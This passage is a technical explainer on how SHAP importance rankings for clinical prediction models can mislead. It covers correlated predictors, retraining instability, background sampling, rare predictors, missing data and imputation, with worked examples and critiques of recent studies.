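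Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most impossible combinations of predictor values and give no credit to predictors the model doesn't use. To draw one for age, the software divides patients into narrow age bands. For patients aged 70 to 75, for instance, it sets every age to 70 and then to 75, and averages the change in the model's output. It repeats this for every band and adds up the changes from youngest to oldest. No age changes by more than five years, so the altered records stay close to real ones. With f = x1, the plot for x1 is a straight line with slope 1, and the plot for x2 is flat.

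An ALE plot describes a group of patients, so it cannot break down one person's prediction. It can also hide interactions, because it averages over patients in whom the predictor has different effects. It offers little protection against impossible patients when the predictor is yes-or-no, because such a predictor cannot be changed in small steps. For example, changing "normal creatinine" to "high creatinine" in a patient with healthy filtration creates the same impossible patient as marginal SHAP does.

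## Does the ranking hold when the model is retrained or SHAP is rerun?

A SHAP ranking can change even if the patients stay the same. Retraining can produce a model that relies on different predictors. Rerunning SHAP on the same model can also give different values, because many versions of the calculation randomly sample background patients or groups of predictors. A larger background sample helps reduce the variation from rerunning SHAP, but not from retraining.

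### Three models with nearly the same output

Suppose that x1 and x2 are standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.95, perhaps blood pressure in the left and right arms. One team's model outputs 2x1, a second team's 2x2 and a third team's x1 + x2. The first two outputs have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.99 with the third. For a patient with a value of 1 on both predictors, every model outputs 2. Marginal SHAP, which ignores the correlation when it fills in absent predictors, divides that 2 as follows:

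| Model | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is correct for its own model. Conditional SHAP, which accounts for the correlation, gives 1.05 to x1 and 0.95 to x2 in the first model and the reverse in the second. The two values are much closer together, but their order still flips.

Patient data may not show which model is best. Suppose x1 and x2 are strongly correlated, and the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. A linear regression fitted to 300 patients would estimate the sum of the two coefficients with a standard error of 0.12, but their difference with a standard error of 0.73. It would show that the coefficients add up to about 2, but very little about which is larger. Two teams with 300 patients each would rank the two predictors differently half the time. Comparing the models' accuracy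 would not help much either, because predicting with 2x1 instead of x1 + x2 raises the mean squared error only from 4.0 to 4.1.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) traces the term to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that researchers who each explain a single model can draw different conclusions from the same data. One response is to report the range of a predictor's importance over all models that predict almost as well as the best one. However, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that this range varies between bootstrap samples (datasets made by drawing patients at random from the original, with replacement). It therefore proposes measuring importance across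 both the good models and the bootstrap samples.

### Why no ranking can suit every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of correlated predictors cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one predictor above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of predictors.

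Suppose one model relies more on x1 and another relies more on x2 (for example, the models 2x1 and 2x2). A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, x1 comes first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts x2 first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The key assumption is that there are two models that predict equally well but rank the two predictors in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, and the conclusion follows from it almost immediately. The proof doesn't use the size of the correlation, but a high correlation makes it more likely that such models exist. They are certain to exist if the two predictors are interchangeable, since swapping the predictors in any model gives an equally accurate model with the importances swapped.

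Rankings become unstable when predictors are both strongly correlated and similar in importance. Real predictors are seldom interchangeable. In one set of loan records, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and their order was stable.

A SHAP plot can still be right about its own model despite the theorem. An engineer checking how a hospital's model uses its inputs needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, but it doesn't have to fit models the hospital never used. Stability matters when a paper presents the ranking as a finding about patients. For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They credit *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) with the earlier observation that rankings across good models are inherently partial, with some pairs left unordered.

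### How boosted trees favour one predictor

Boosted trees can rely on one of several similar predictors more than the others. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated five equally important predictors with correlations of 0.9. As a single model added more trees, the leading predictor's share of the importance grew. When the researchers divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

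They suggest that the predictor chosen by the first tree gains a lasting advantage because each later tree fits the errors that remain. The simulation supports the effect better than it supports this explanation. In a simple linear version where the outcome is x1 + x2, a small step that fits x1 lowers x1's covariance with the remaining errors from 1.95 to 1.755, but lowers x2's only to 1.765. The next step would therefore favour x2.

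*The Attribution Impossibility* also gives a formula for the size of the imbalance, which needs assumptions that the theorem does not. One is that a predictor's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Another is that, in a model with T trees and a correlation of ρ, the first predictor chosen gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and a similar predictor gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). Dividing one by the other gives

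importance ratio = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula for the ratio of splits, 1/(1 − r²), is also the variance inflation factor for two predictors. With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.95, it gives 91 splits to one predictor and 9 to the other, a ratio of 10.3. In simulations with the same correlation, Caraker and colleagues measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees. In the deepest trees the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance in those trees had little to do with correlation. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, which overstates its accuracy at 0.95, where it gives about four to eight times the measured ratios. They verified their mathematics with Lean, a computer proof checker, which can confirm that the ratio follows from the assumptions but not that XGBoost satisfies them.

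With LASSO, the ratio is infinite when the model drops one of the two predictors. A random forest trains its trees independently, so interchangeable predictors approach equal importance as the number of trees grows.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues measured how common unstable rankings are by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. For every pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5, they counted how many of the 20 models ranked the pair in the less common order. They classed a dataset as unstable if at least three models (more than 10%) did so for at least one pair. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

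The researchers write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but their survey did not test that, because the unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, including the bottom. Datasets with more predictors also have more pairs, and so more chances to fail. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 predictors, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more. The researchers also report instability in six of nine datasets they class as healthcare-related, but one of the nine is about software defects and another is about the biodegradability of chemicals. They acknowledge that datasets chosen for testing algorithms may not be typical.

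In a widely used set of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Of 50 XGBoost models, 52% ranked the two in one order and 48% in the other. If a study trained one model and reported perimeter as more important than area, a retrained model would have only about an even chance of giving the same order.

A ranking can look stable only because the training procedure has no randomness. XGBoost normally gives different models with different seeds only if each tree uses a random subset of patients or predictors. When the researchers switched this sampling off, 50 models with different seeds produced identical rankings. When they instead varied the training patients, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when they kept the patients fixed and used XGBoost's usual sampling.

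The apparent stability also depends on how researchers measure it. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which concerns goods transport, not patients, compared SHAP rankings of 47 predictors across 190 pairs of retrained models. Rank correlations averaged 0.92 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. Much of the disagreement among the tree models came from predictors that barely mattered. Their top five changed little, with an overlap of 0.76 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same five. The overlap for a neural network was only 0.38, roughly what two models get if they share two or three of their top five.

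### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models with different seeds and averaging each predictor's mean absolute SHAP value across them. For the three models in the table, x1 and x2 would come out equal. The drawback is that the team has to report ties where readers may have hoped for a ranking.

In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so the researchers treat two predictors as tied if their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. They also estimate how many models a team needs to get the order of two predictors right 95% of the time:

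number of models = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true gap in average importance, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If the gap is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the tumour perimeter and area, the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. If the true gap is zero, no number of models will produce a reliable order.

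In a simulation with correlations of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversed pairs from 18.7% to 3.7%. Recalculating SHAP for a single model on resampled patients left the rate at 18.8%, because the model's choice between similar predictors never changed. *First-Mover Bias* reports a similar benefit from averaging in the breast tumour data, where agreement between repeated rankings (1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 for the best single model to 0.86 for a plain average over seeds. It reached 0.93 when the researchers also varied the models' settings and selected a diverse group. In the paper's simulation, a bigger model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all.

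Averaging over models that differ only in their seed has a limitation that the theorem does not address. These models learn from the same patients, so they share any chance patterns in those patients' data. For example, refitting an ordinary linear regression a thousand times to the same 300 patients gives the same coefficients every time. The order of x1 and x2 would never change across these refits, but a new sample of 300 patients would reverse it half the time. A team needs to resample the patients as well to find out whether the ranking would hold in other patients.

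### Running SHAP again on the same model

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used two random seeds to separate the effect of retraining the model from the effect of rerunning SHAP. One seed controlled the model's training, and the other controlled which 100 records SHAP used as background. They varied each seed in turn while holding the other fixed, and compared the explanations for the same person across five runs.

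On the two smaller datasets, one of 392 women tested for diabetes and one of 988 loan applicants, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. The reverse was true on two datasets of about 45,000 records each. A likely reason is that the model varies less between retrainings when the training set is large, while a SHAP background of 100 records is just as noisy whatever the size of the dataset. But the datasets differ in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that size is the cause.

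In the diabetes data, which had eight predictors, the leading predictor changed in at least one of five SHAP runs for 11.4% of the test patients (nine out of 79), even with the neural network held fixed. In the larger credit-scoring dataset, the figure was 67.7%. The SHAP values changed very little, so a summary based on their size would have suggested that the explanations were stable, but the changes were enough to reorder predictors that were nearly tied.

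For a linear model, marginal SHAP values depend on the background sample only through each predictor's mean. With 100 randomly chosen patients, the standard error of that mean is a tenth of the predictor's standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated, standardised predictors have coefficients of 1, and their true SHAP values for a patient are 0.50 and 0.45. SHAP would rank them in the wrong order in about 36% of runs with 100 background patients, and in about 13% with 1,000.

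The ranking for the whole group is much more stable. In a linear model, a different background mean shifts a predictor's SHAP values by the same amount for every patient, which increases some absolute values and decreases others. If the predictor is normally distributed, shifting the background mean by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the mean absolute SHAP value by about 0.5%. Background noise is therefore mainly a problem for charts that explain a single patient's prediction.

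With a small dataset, the whole training set can serve as the background. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training patients for the diabetes models, the disagreement almost disappeared. Eight predictors form only 256 groups, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every group instead of sampling. In the credit-scoring data, the top three predictors changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and still changed in 19% with 1,600.

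Having many predictors makes the problem worse, because KernelSHAP must then sample the groups of predictors too. In a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 predictors, the leading predictor changed for just over half of the 84 test patients. TreeSHAP doesn't sample groups, so it returns the same values whenever the model and the background data stay the same.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Some users save time by replacing the background data with a few cluster centres. This made the runs agree closely with each other, but in the credit-scoring data their top three predictors differed from those calculated with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The cluster centres form a different background, so SHAP was consistently calculating a different quantity.

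### ShapleyVIC: pooling the near-optimal models

Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, introduce ShapleyVIC, a method that explains a set of good models instead of one. They fit a logistic regression, generate random variations of its coefficients, and keep the models whose prediction loss is no more than 5% above the minimum. For each model they calculate SAGE values, which apply the Shapley formula to the reduction in prediction error instead of to a patient's predicted risk. They then pool the values with a random-effects meta-analysis, as if each model were a separate study. This gives each predictor an average importance and a 95% prediction interval for its importance in another near-optimal model. If the whole interval is above zero, they call the predictor significant.

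One test of ShapleyVIC used data from 20,000 intensive care patients, with 21 predictors of death within 24 hours and 350 near-optimal models. Six of the top seven predictors were the same as in an ordinary SHAP ranking of the best model, and the five that ShapleyVIC ranked last were not significant. Creatinine ranked 14th by SHAP and 13th by ShapleyVIC, but it was among the top seven in 19 of the 350 models, where haemoglobin and haematocrit ranked lower. A hospital could evidently use a model that relied heavily on creatinine and lose little accuracy.

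The 5% limit is a judgement about what makes a useful model, not a measure of statistical uncertainty. With 17,000 patients in the training set, an ordinary significance test would reject many of the models that the limit allows. The intervals therefore describe how much importance can vary among acceptable models, not how much it would vary in new samples of patients. Ning and colleagues also replace negative SAGE values with positive ones for strongly correlated predictors, because they hypothesise that large negative values are a side effect of correlation. They call this a pragmatic solution, but it can make noise look like importance.

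*Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2024) used ShapleyVIC to study survival in 7,490 people in Singapore who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Of 20 predictors, 13 were significant. Race was not, although it was significant in a single logistic regression. After removing the non-significant predictors, the researchers built a nine-predictor model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, compared with 0.860 for an 11-predictor model that included race. This is good evidence that the model can predict survival about as well without race. It does not show that race is unrelated to survival, because in the 11-predictor model Malay patients had 0.64 times the odds of survival of Chinese patients, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.86.

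The researchers also repeated the analysis in smaller random samples. With 500 patients, ShapleyVIC still identified most of the important predictors, while logistic regression found only four significant ones. ShapleyVIC also identified gender and bystander use of a defibrillator, which had not been significant in the main analysis. With 150 patients, its results were unstable.

### Choosing a steadier model to explain

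Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, took a simpler approach. They studied 1,961 middle-aged and older adults in Mexico, 78.7% of whom had a slow walking speed, a weak grip or poor balance. Logistic regression predicted these deficits at least as well as eight other methods. It used ridge regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Accuracy barely changed over a wide range of penalty strengths, so the researchers had many equally good models to choose from. For the SHAP analysis, they used the most strongly penalised model whose loss was within one standard error of the lowest. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.749, compared with 0.751 for the model tuned for prediction.

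The three models at the start of this section show why a stronger penalty helps. The squared coefficients add up to 4 for 2x1 and for 2x2, but only 2 for x1 + x2. If the predictions are almost equally good, ridge regularisation pushes the fit towards x1 + x2, which shares its reliance between the two predictors. This makes the ranking steadier, but because the penalty produces the sharing, equal SHAP values are not evidence that both predictors matter equally in patients. The SHAP plot also describes a slightly different model from the one tuned for prediction. A team could avoid this mismatch by using the more strongly penalised model for both prediction and explanation, after checking that the penalty has not pulled the predicted risks too close to the average.

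Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues removed the randomness in SHAP itself by using the exact linear formula with the whole sample as background. They then refitted the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples and reported a 95% interval for each predictor's rank. Age always ranked first, with an interval of 1 to 1, and the interval for sex was 2 to 7. Body mass index ranked 12th of 20, but its interval was 8 to 20, so its exact rank is very unreliable.

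They also found an agreement of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the rankings from 50 cross-validation models. This is less reassuring than it looks because any two of those models shared most of their training patients. The bootstrap intervals are more informative because they show which positions are uncertain.

The researchers also added up each person's SHAP values within groups such as body measurements and blood tests. Grouping helps when predictors are correlated, but it helps less for body mass index, because the product of body mass index and age was a separate predictor in another group. That product ranked fifth, and SHAP may have assigned it some of the importance that body mass index would otherwise have received.

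A fairly stable rank does not guarantee that a predictor improves the predictions. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, ranked sixth with an interval of 2 to 9. Yet adding it and the four other blood tests to a model with age, sex, body measurements and blood pressure raised the area under the ROC curve only from 0.748 to 0.751.

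## What goes wrong when predictors are rare, sparsely observed or missing?

A sparse predictor is zero, absent or unrecorded for most patients. An inherited disease may be sparse because few people have it, whereas a lactate result is sparse in an emergency department because doctors order the test only for some patients. A strong predictor can fall to the bottom of a SHAP ranking because it is rare. When results are missing, SHAP values can reflect the doctor's decision to order a test rather than the patient's lactate level. Conditional SHAP also needs patients who match on several predictors at once, and a dataset may contain none.

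### A strong predictor that few patients have

Suppose a logistic regression includes a yes-or-no predictor with a positive coefficient β, and a proportion p of patients have it. The predictor's background mean is p. By the linear formula, its marginal SHAP value is β(1 − p) for patients who have it (carriers) and −βp for everyone else. Averaging the sizes of these values over all patients gives

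mean absolute SHAP value = p × β(1 − p) + (1 − p) × βp = 2βp(1 − p)

The result is largest when half the patients have the predictor, and shrinks almost in proportion to p when p is small. The table compares a strong, rare predictor with a weak, common one. The last two rows are calculated for each predictor separately, assuming a 5% risk of death in patients without it.

| | Rare predictor | Common predictor |
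|---|---|---|
| Proportion of patients who have it | 1% | 50% |
| Coefficient (log-odds) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Odds ratio | 20 | 1.35 |
| SHAP value of a carrier | 2.97 | 0.15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.059 | 0.15 |
| Risk of death in carriers | 51% | 6.6% |
| Correlation with death | 0.20 | 0.035 |

The common predictor ranks higher by mean absolute SHAP value, even though the rare one raises a carrier's risk from 5% to 51%. The rare predictor would need a coefficient of about 7.6, an odds ratio of nearly 2,000, to match the common predictor's mean absolute SHAP value. The rare predictor ranks higher by correlation.

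The orders differ partly because rarity reduces a correlation less than it reduces a mean absolute SHAP value. The mean absolute SHAP value contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 25 times smaller when p is 1% than when it is 50%. A correlation contains the square root of that factor, which is only five times smaller. Ranking by the root mean square of the SHAP values instead would put the rare predictor first, at 0.30 against 0.15. It would also narrowly lead on the probability scale, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.92 percentage points against 0.82.

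A low ranking for the rare predictor is not necessarily a mistake. Among 10,000 patients, the 100 carriers of the rare predictor would have 46 more deaths than at a 5% risk, and the 5,000 carriers of the common predictor would have 82 more. A health department might reasonably care more about the common predictor, but a doctor treating a carrier of the rare one needs to know about its SHAP value of 2.97. A beeswarm plot would show the rare predictor's carriers as a few dots far to the right of a dense cluster near zero. A bar chart would hide this high value, and a chart of only the top ten predictors might omit the rare predictor altogether.

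### The ceiling on a rare predictor's correlation

The correlation matrix also understates rare predictors, though for a different reason. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the predictor and 500 die. The strongest possible positive association is that all 100 carriers die. In the phi formula, a is then 100, b is 0, c is 400 and d is 9,500, which gives a correlation of only 0.44. In general, if a proportion m of patients have the outcome and p is no larger than m, the ceiling is

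maximum correlation = √[p(1 − m) / (m(1 − p))]

The rare predictor's correlation of 0.20 looks weak on a colour scale that runs to 1, but it is almost half the maximum possible for that predictor.

The limit is much tighter for a protective predictor. If none of the 100 carriers died, the correlation would be −0.02, and the predictor's cell in a heat map would have almost no colour.

### Too few carriers to estimate an effect

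A rare predictor's SHAP value depends on a coefficient estimated largely from the few patients who have the predictor. In a study of 1,000 patients, about ten would have it, and five of those would die. If 50 of the other 990 patients died, the estimated coefficient would be 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 4.2. One more death among the ten would raise the estimate to 3.3, and one fewer would lower it to 2.5. The predictor's SHAP value for each of the ten would change by nearly as much.

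The common predictor's coefficient has a narrower interval, from about −0.2 to 0.8, but it includes zero. SHAP would therefore rank a predictor that may have no association with death above one that is almost certainly associated with it. Readers could not tell this from a SHAP bar chart, because the bars show the size of the fitted effects and not the evidence for them.

The usual count of events per variable can miss this problem. The study has 55 deaths and five candidate predictors, or 11 events per variable, which seems adequate, but only five of the deaths occurred in patients with the rare predictor.

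In smaller studies, an ordinary logistic regression may have no finite estimate for a rare predictor's coefficient. This happens when all the patients with the predictor die or all survive, and there is about a one-in-four chance of that if only three patients have it. The software may then report an enormous coefficient or fail to converge. A penalised regression gives a finite estimate, but the size of the penalty largely determines it.

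Boosted trees can instead understate the importance of a rare predictor. LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree package, by default requires at least 20 training patients at the end of each branch. It could not separate ten patients with a rare risk factor from everyone else, so that factor's marginal SHAP value would be zero however strongly it was associated with death.

### Conditional SHAP without enough matching patients

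Sundararajan and Najmi consider the case where software calculates conditional SHAP by looking for exact matches in the raw data, but each of the patient's values is unique. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%, and a patient has a predicted risk of 30% and five laboratory results, each unique to that patient. Whichever result the software fixes first, the only match is the patient being explained, so the average rises from 10% to 30% at that step and the other four results add nothing.

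Each result comes first in a fifth of the orderings, so each gets a SHAP value of four percentage points, even if the model uses only one of the five. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of random noise to their diabetes data would give all ten predictors identical attributions, even though body mass index dominated the model and sex was ignored.

One variable with a different value for each patient is enough to distort the result. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, half the patients smoke, and an analyst includes the hospital record number in the SHAP explanation. For a smoker, fixing smoking first raises the average prediction from 15% to 20%. Fixing the record number first does the same, because it identifies the patient. SHAP averages over the two orders, so smoking and the record number each get 2.5 percentage points, although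 the model never uses the record number.

Even after laboratory values are rounded, there can be few patients who match on several of them. If a tenth of patients share each rounded value and the values are independent, only one patient in 1,000 matches on three.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tried smoothing, which counts patients as matching if they are close enough on each present predictor. They tried limits of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which gave different attributions, and found no clear way to choose between them. For an average patient in a dataset of 442, with independent, normally distributed predictors, the expected number of matches is:

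| Predictors present | Within 0.1 standard deviations | Within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 70 |
| Two | 3 | 11 |
| Three | 0.2 | 2 |

Widening the limit gives more matches but includes patients who are less alike. Patients with unusual results have the fewest matches, and they are often the ones whose predictions a doctor most wants explained.

Other methods estimate the conditional averages without looking for matches. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts estimation methods into six classes. Four average the model's output over sampled or reweighted values of the absent predictors, and one of them assumes independence, which gives marginal SHAP. The other two train regression models to predict the original model's output from the predictors that are present. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation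 Models* (2026) describes how a single regression can cover every group of predictors. With three predictors, each patient's record becomes six training records. Each of these has a different group of values set to zero, and extra columns indicate which values are present.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this regression approach can bring back the original problem. The regression that best fits the training data reproduces the raw-data averages exactly. If a patient's sodium value is unique, a sufficiently flexible regression can memorise that patient's predicted risk and return it whenever that value appears.

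They tested this with the model 10x1 − 10x2 and a third predictor that the model did not use. All three predictors were independent. The patient had values of 3, −3 and 10, so the output was 60, and correct conditional SHAP values would be 30, 30 and 0. Even with 100,000 records, the learned estimator assigned more credit to the unused predictor than it did, on average, to the two used ones. Sampling from a smoothed version of the data also failed with about 1,000 records, but it assigned almost no credit to the unused predictor once there were more than 10,000.

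This was a deliberately severe test. A value ten standard deviations from the mean is practically impossible in normally distributed data, and the learned estimator was a nearest-neighbour method, which is especially prone to copying individual records. Yeh and colleagues accept that strong regularisation may prevent memorisation. Training the regression on other patients should also help, because the regression could not then memorise the patient being explained. But a large dataset alone does not make conditional SHAP values trustworthy.

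### Filling in missing values

A predictor that is "absent" in a SHAP calculation has a recorded value that SHAP temporarily hides, unlike a missing value, which was never recorded. Model developers have to deal with missing values before calculating SHAP, usually by dropping incomplete records or by imputation (filling the gaps with estimates).

Imputation changes both the correlation matrix and the SHAP values. Suppose an outcome equals a patient's standardised lactate plus random noise. Breathing rate has a correlation of 0.5 with lactate but adds nothing to the prediction once lactate is known. A computer fault then deletes half the lactate results at random. The team fills the gaps, fits a linear regression with both predictors and calculates marginal SHAP values:

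| Value used to fill each gap | Correlation between lactate and breathing rate | Mean absolute SHAP, lactate | Mean absolute SHAP, breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average lactate | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Lactate of a random patient | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Lactate predicted from breathing rate | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0 |

Replacing missing lactate values with averages or random values weakens the lactate signal, so the model uses breathing rate as a proxy. With random values, the two predictors end up with equal importance. Predicting the missing lactate from breathing rate restores the correct coefficients, but it exaggerates the correlation between the two predictors. It also hides some of the model's reliance on breathing rate, because "lactate" is now a rescaled breathing rate in half the patients. A mistake in recording breathing rate would change these patients'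 predicted risk even though breathing rate has a SHAP value of zero.

A more careful method is multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which predicts each incomplete variable from the others, adds random variation, and produces several completed datasets. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) lists earlier studies in which explanations changed with how missing values were handled, including one in which Shapley values differed strongly between imputation methods. It also notes that none of those studies measured the uncertainty that imputation adds. A team that explains only one completed dataset will make its ranking look more certain than it is. Repeating the analysis on each completed dataset would show how much the ranking varies.

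### Did the doctor order the test?

Results may be missing at random when a computer fault deletes them, but not when a doctor chose not to order the test. A boosted-tree model can therefore use a missing result as a sign that the patient looked well, as with the unmeasured sodium in Leiden.

Suppose a model uses only lactate. Half the patients have no test, 35% have a normal result and 15% have a high one, and their predicted log-odds of death are −3.2, −2.2 and −1.0. The average is −2.52, so the SHAP values for lactate are:

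- no test: −0.68
- normal result: +0.32
- high result: +1.52

A normal result appears to raise the risk because half the comparison patients seemed too well to need the test. Adding a yes-or-no predictor for whether staff measured lactate makes this clearer. In a linear version of the model that makes the same predictions, a patient with a normal result gets +0.50 for having the test and −0.18 for the result. Separating the two matters if the hospital starts testing everybody on arrival, because the model would overestimate the risk of many patients who previously would not have been tested.

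Random imputation removes the information that a test was missing. *ITU-DESC* (2026) checked whether this affected the SHAP ranking for a dementia risk score developed in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. It refitted a boosted-tree model with the same 38 predictors, but used the model's built-in handling of missing values instead of imputation. The top six predictors, including age, a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease and the number of medications, were the same with both methods. Length of mobile phone use changed most, falling from 25th to 34th.

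This is reassuring for the predictors at the top of that ranking, and the developers sensibly based their interpretation on those that ranked highly both times. The result may not apply to hospital records. UK Biobank collects most of its measurements under a research protocol, so a missing value is probably weaker evidence about a participant's health than a missing test is about a hospital patient's.

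*Mission imputable* (Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link between testing and illness. The study used American hospital records of 3,337 patients with COVID-19 to predict admission to intensive care. Only 317 patients had results for all 28 laboratory measurements. Of these, 281 (89%) went to intensive care, compared with 1,059 (32%) of the whole group. Dropping incomplete records would therefore leave few patients with milder illness.

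The SHAP rankings differed too. In the complete records, the model relied heavily on carbon dioxide in the blood and some markers of inflammation. After imputation in the full group, carbon dioxide was still a leading predictor, but so were blood acidity, blood oxygen and a broader set of inflammation and immune markers. Saha Roy and colleagues conclude that imputation reveals risk factors hidden in the smaller group.

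Their comparison cannot separate the effect of imputation from the effect of adding 3,020 less severely ill patients. A fairer test would delete values from complete records, impute them, and compare SHAP rankings for the same patients before and after. Saha Roy and colleagues did delete values this way, but only to measure how accurate the imputed values were.

Imputation may also give patients without a blood gas test values that are too abnormal, because it is based on patients whose doctors were worried enough to order one. Intensive care units measure blood gases routinely, so if the records included tests from after admission to the unit, having a result would partly reveal the outcome.

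Saha Roy and colleagues also studied 1,591 patients from a Brazilian hospital. The leading predictors of a COVID-19 diagnosis were much the same in complete and imputed data, with white-cell and platelet counts near the top. The ranking of predictors of deterioration changed more, with infections by other viruses gaining weight.

### Predictors missing from a whole source

When researchers merge datasets, one of them may lack a predictor entirely. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, combined 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to an American telephone survey. The survey had no blood tests, so they filled in the median blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over two to three months) for about 72% of the combined records. Doctors use both tests to diagnose diabetes, but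 the tests ranked only fifth and sixth by SHAP, and their permutation importance was close to zero.

The paper explains the low permutation importance by saying that shuffling a constant changes nothing. This explanation is only partly right, because 28% of the records had real results. Shuffling would replace most of those results with the median, which should make the predictions for those patients much worse if the model used the tests properly.

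Filling in missing values with the median can also reveal where a record came from. A tree that isolates that exact value can separate survey respondents, 13.9% of whom had diabetes, from clinical patients, 8.5% of whom did. Part of a blood test's SHAP value could then reflect the source of the record.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.978 in the clinical data, 0.782 in the survey data and 0.848 in the merged data. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the difference between the clinical and merged results to imputation, but the merged data also include the survey respondents, so the two figures describe different groups of people. The survey respondents never had the blood tests, so better imputation could not have recovered their results.

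Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, ran a more controlled test by deleting predictors from complete data and comparing the results with a reference calculated from 16,900 complete records. They explained models that predicted a cognitive test score from nine predictors in patients at American Alzheimer's centres. They kept 300 complete records and created three artificial sites of about 3,750 patients, each missing three predictors, such as age, sex and race at one site. They measured each predictor's overall importance based on prediction error, like the SAGE values in ShapleyVIC, rather than each patient's SHAP values.

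For three of the four models, replacing missing values with averages and using all the patients gave less accurate importance values than using only the 300 patients with complete data. With a neural network, the mean squared error was 21.5 with imputation and 7.1 without it. The imputed results were consistently wrong, but they varied so little between repetitions that a team could easily mistake them for reliable.

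Li, Fan and colleagues propose FUSHAP, a method that starts from the patients with complete data and uses the other sites only to correct for chance differences between those patients and the wider population. It had the lowest error for all four models, between 1.0 and 3.3. In simulations, it needed at least 200 patients with complete data and performed poorly with 100.

They also report that MICE was no better than filling in averages, but this was almost inevitable because the simulated predictors were independent, so MICE could not use one to predict another's missing values. They left MICE out of the Alzheimer's analysis, where it might have done better because it could, for example, have used sex and age to estimate height. In some simulations, imputation distorted the size of the importance values more than their order. In the linear simulation, the ranking after imputation had a correlation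 of 0.99 with the true ranking.

### Choosing background data when outcomes are rare

If 9% of patients die, a random background of 100 patients contains about nine who died. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues argue that such a background provides too little information about patients who die. They studied a neural network that used 21 variables to predict deaths in hospital, using American intensive care records with a death rate of 8.8%. They compared a background with that death rate to one of the same size in which half the patients had died.

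Fourteen points on the beeswarm plot were marked as odd, such as an age value that did not fit the general pattern of higher predicted risk in older patients. Balancing the background data removed 11 of them. Also balancing the patients being explained removed two more, and the last seemed to be a genuinely unusual chloride result. Models built from the top-ranked variables generally predicted deaths better when the ranking came from balanced data.

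The better predictions are useful evidence for teams that use SHAP to choose variables. The tidier plot is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct SHAP values for those patients, so an odd point could be either an error in the SHAP approximation or a real interaction in the model.

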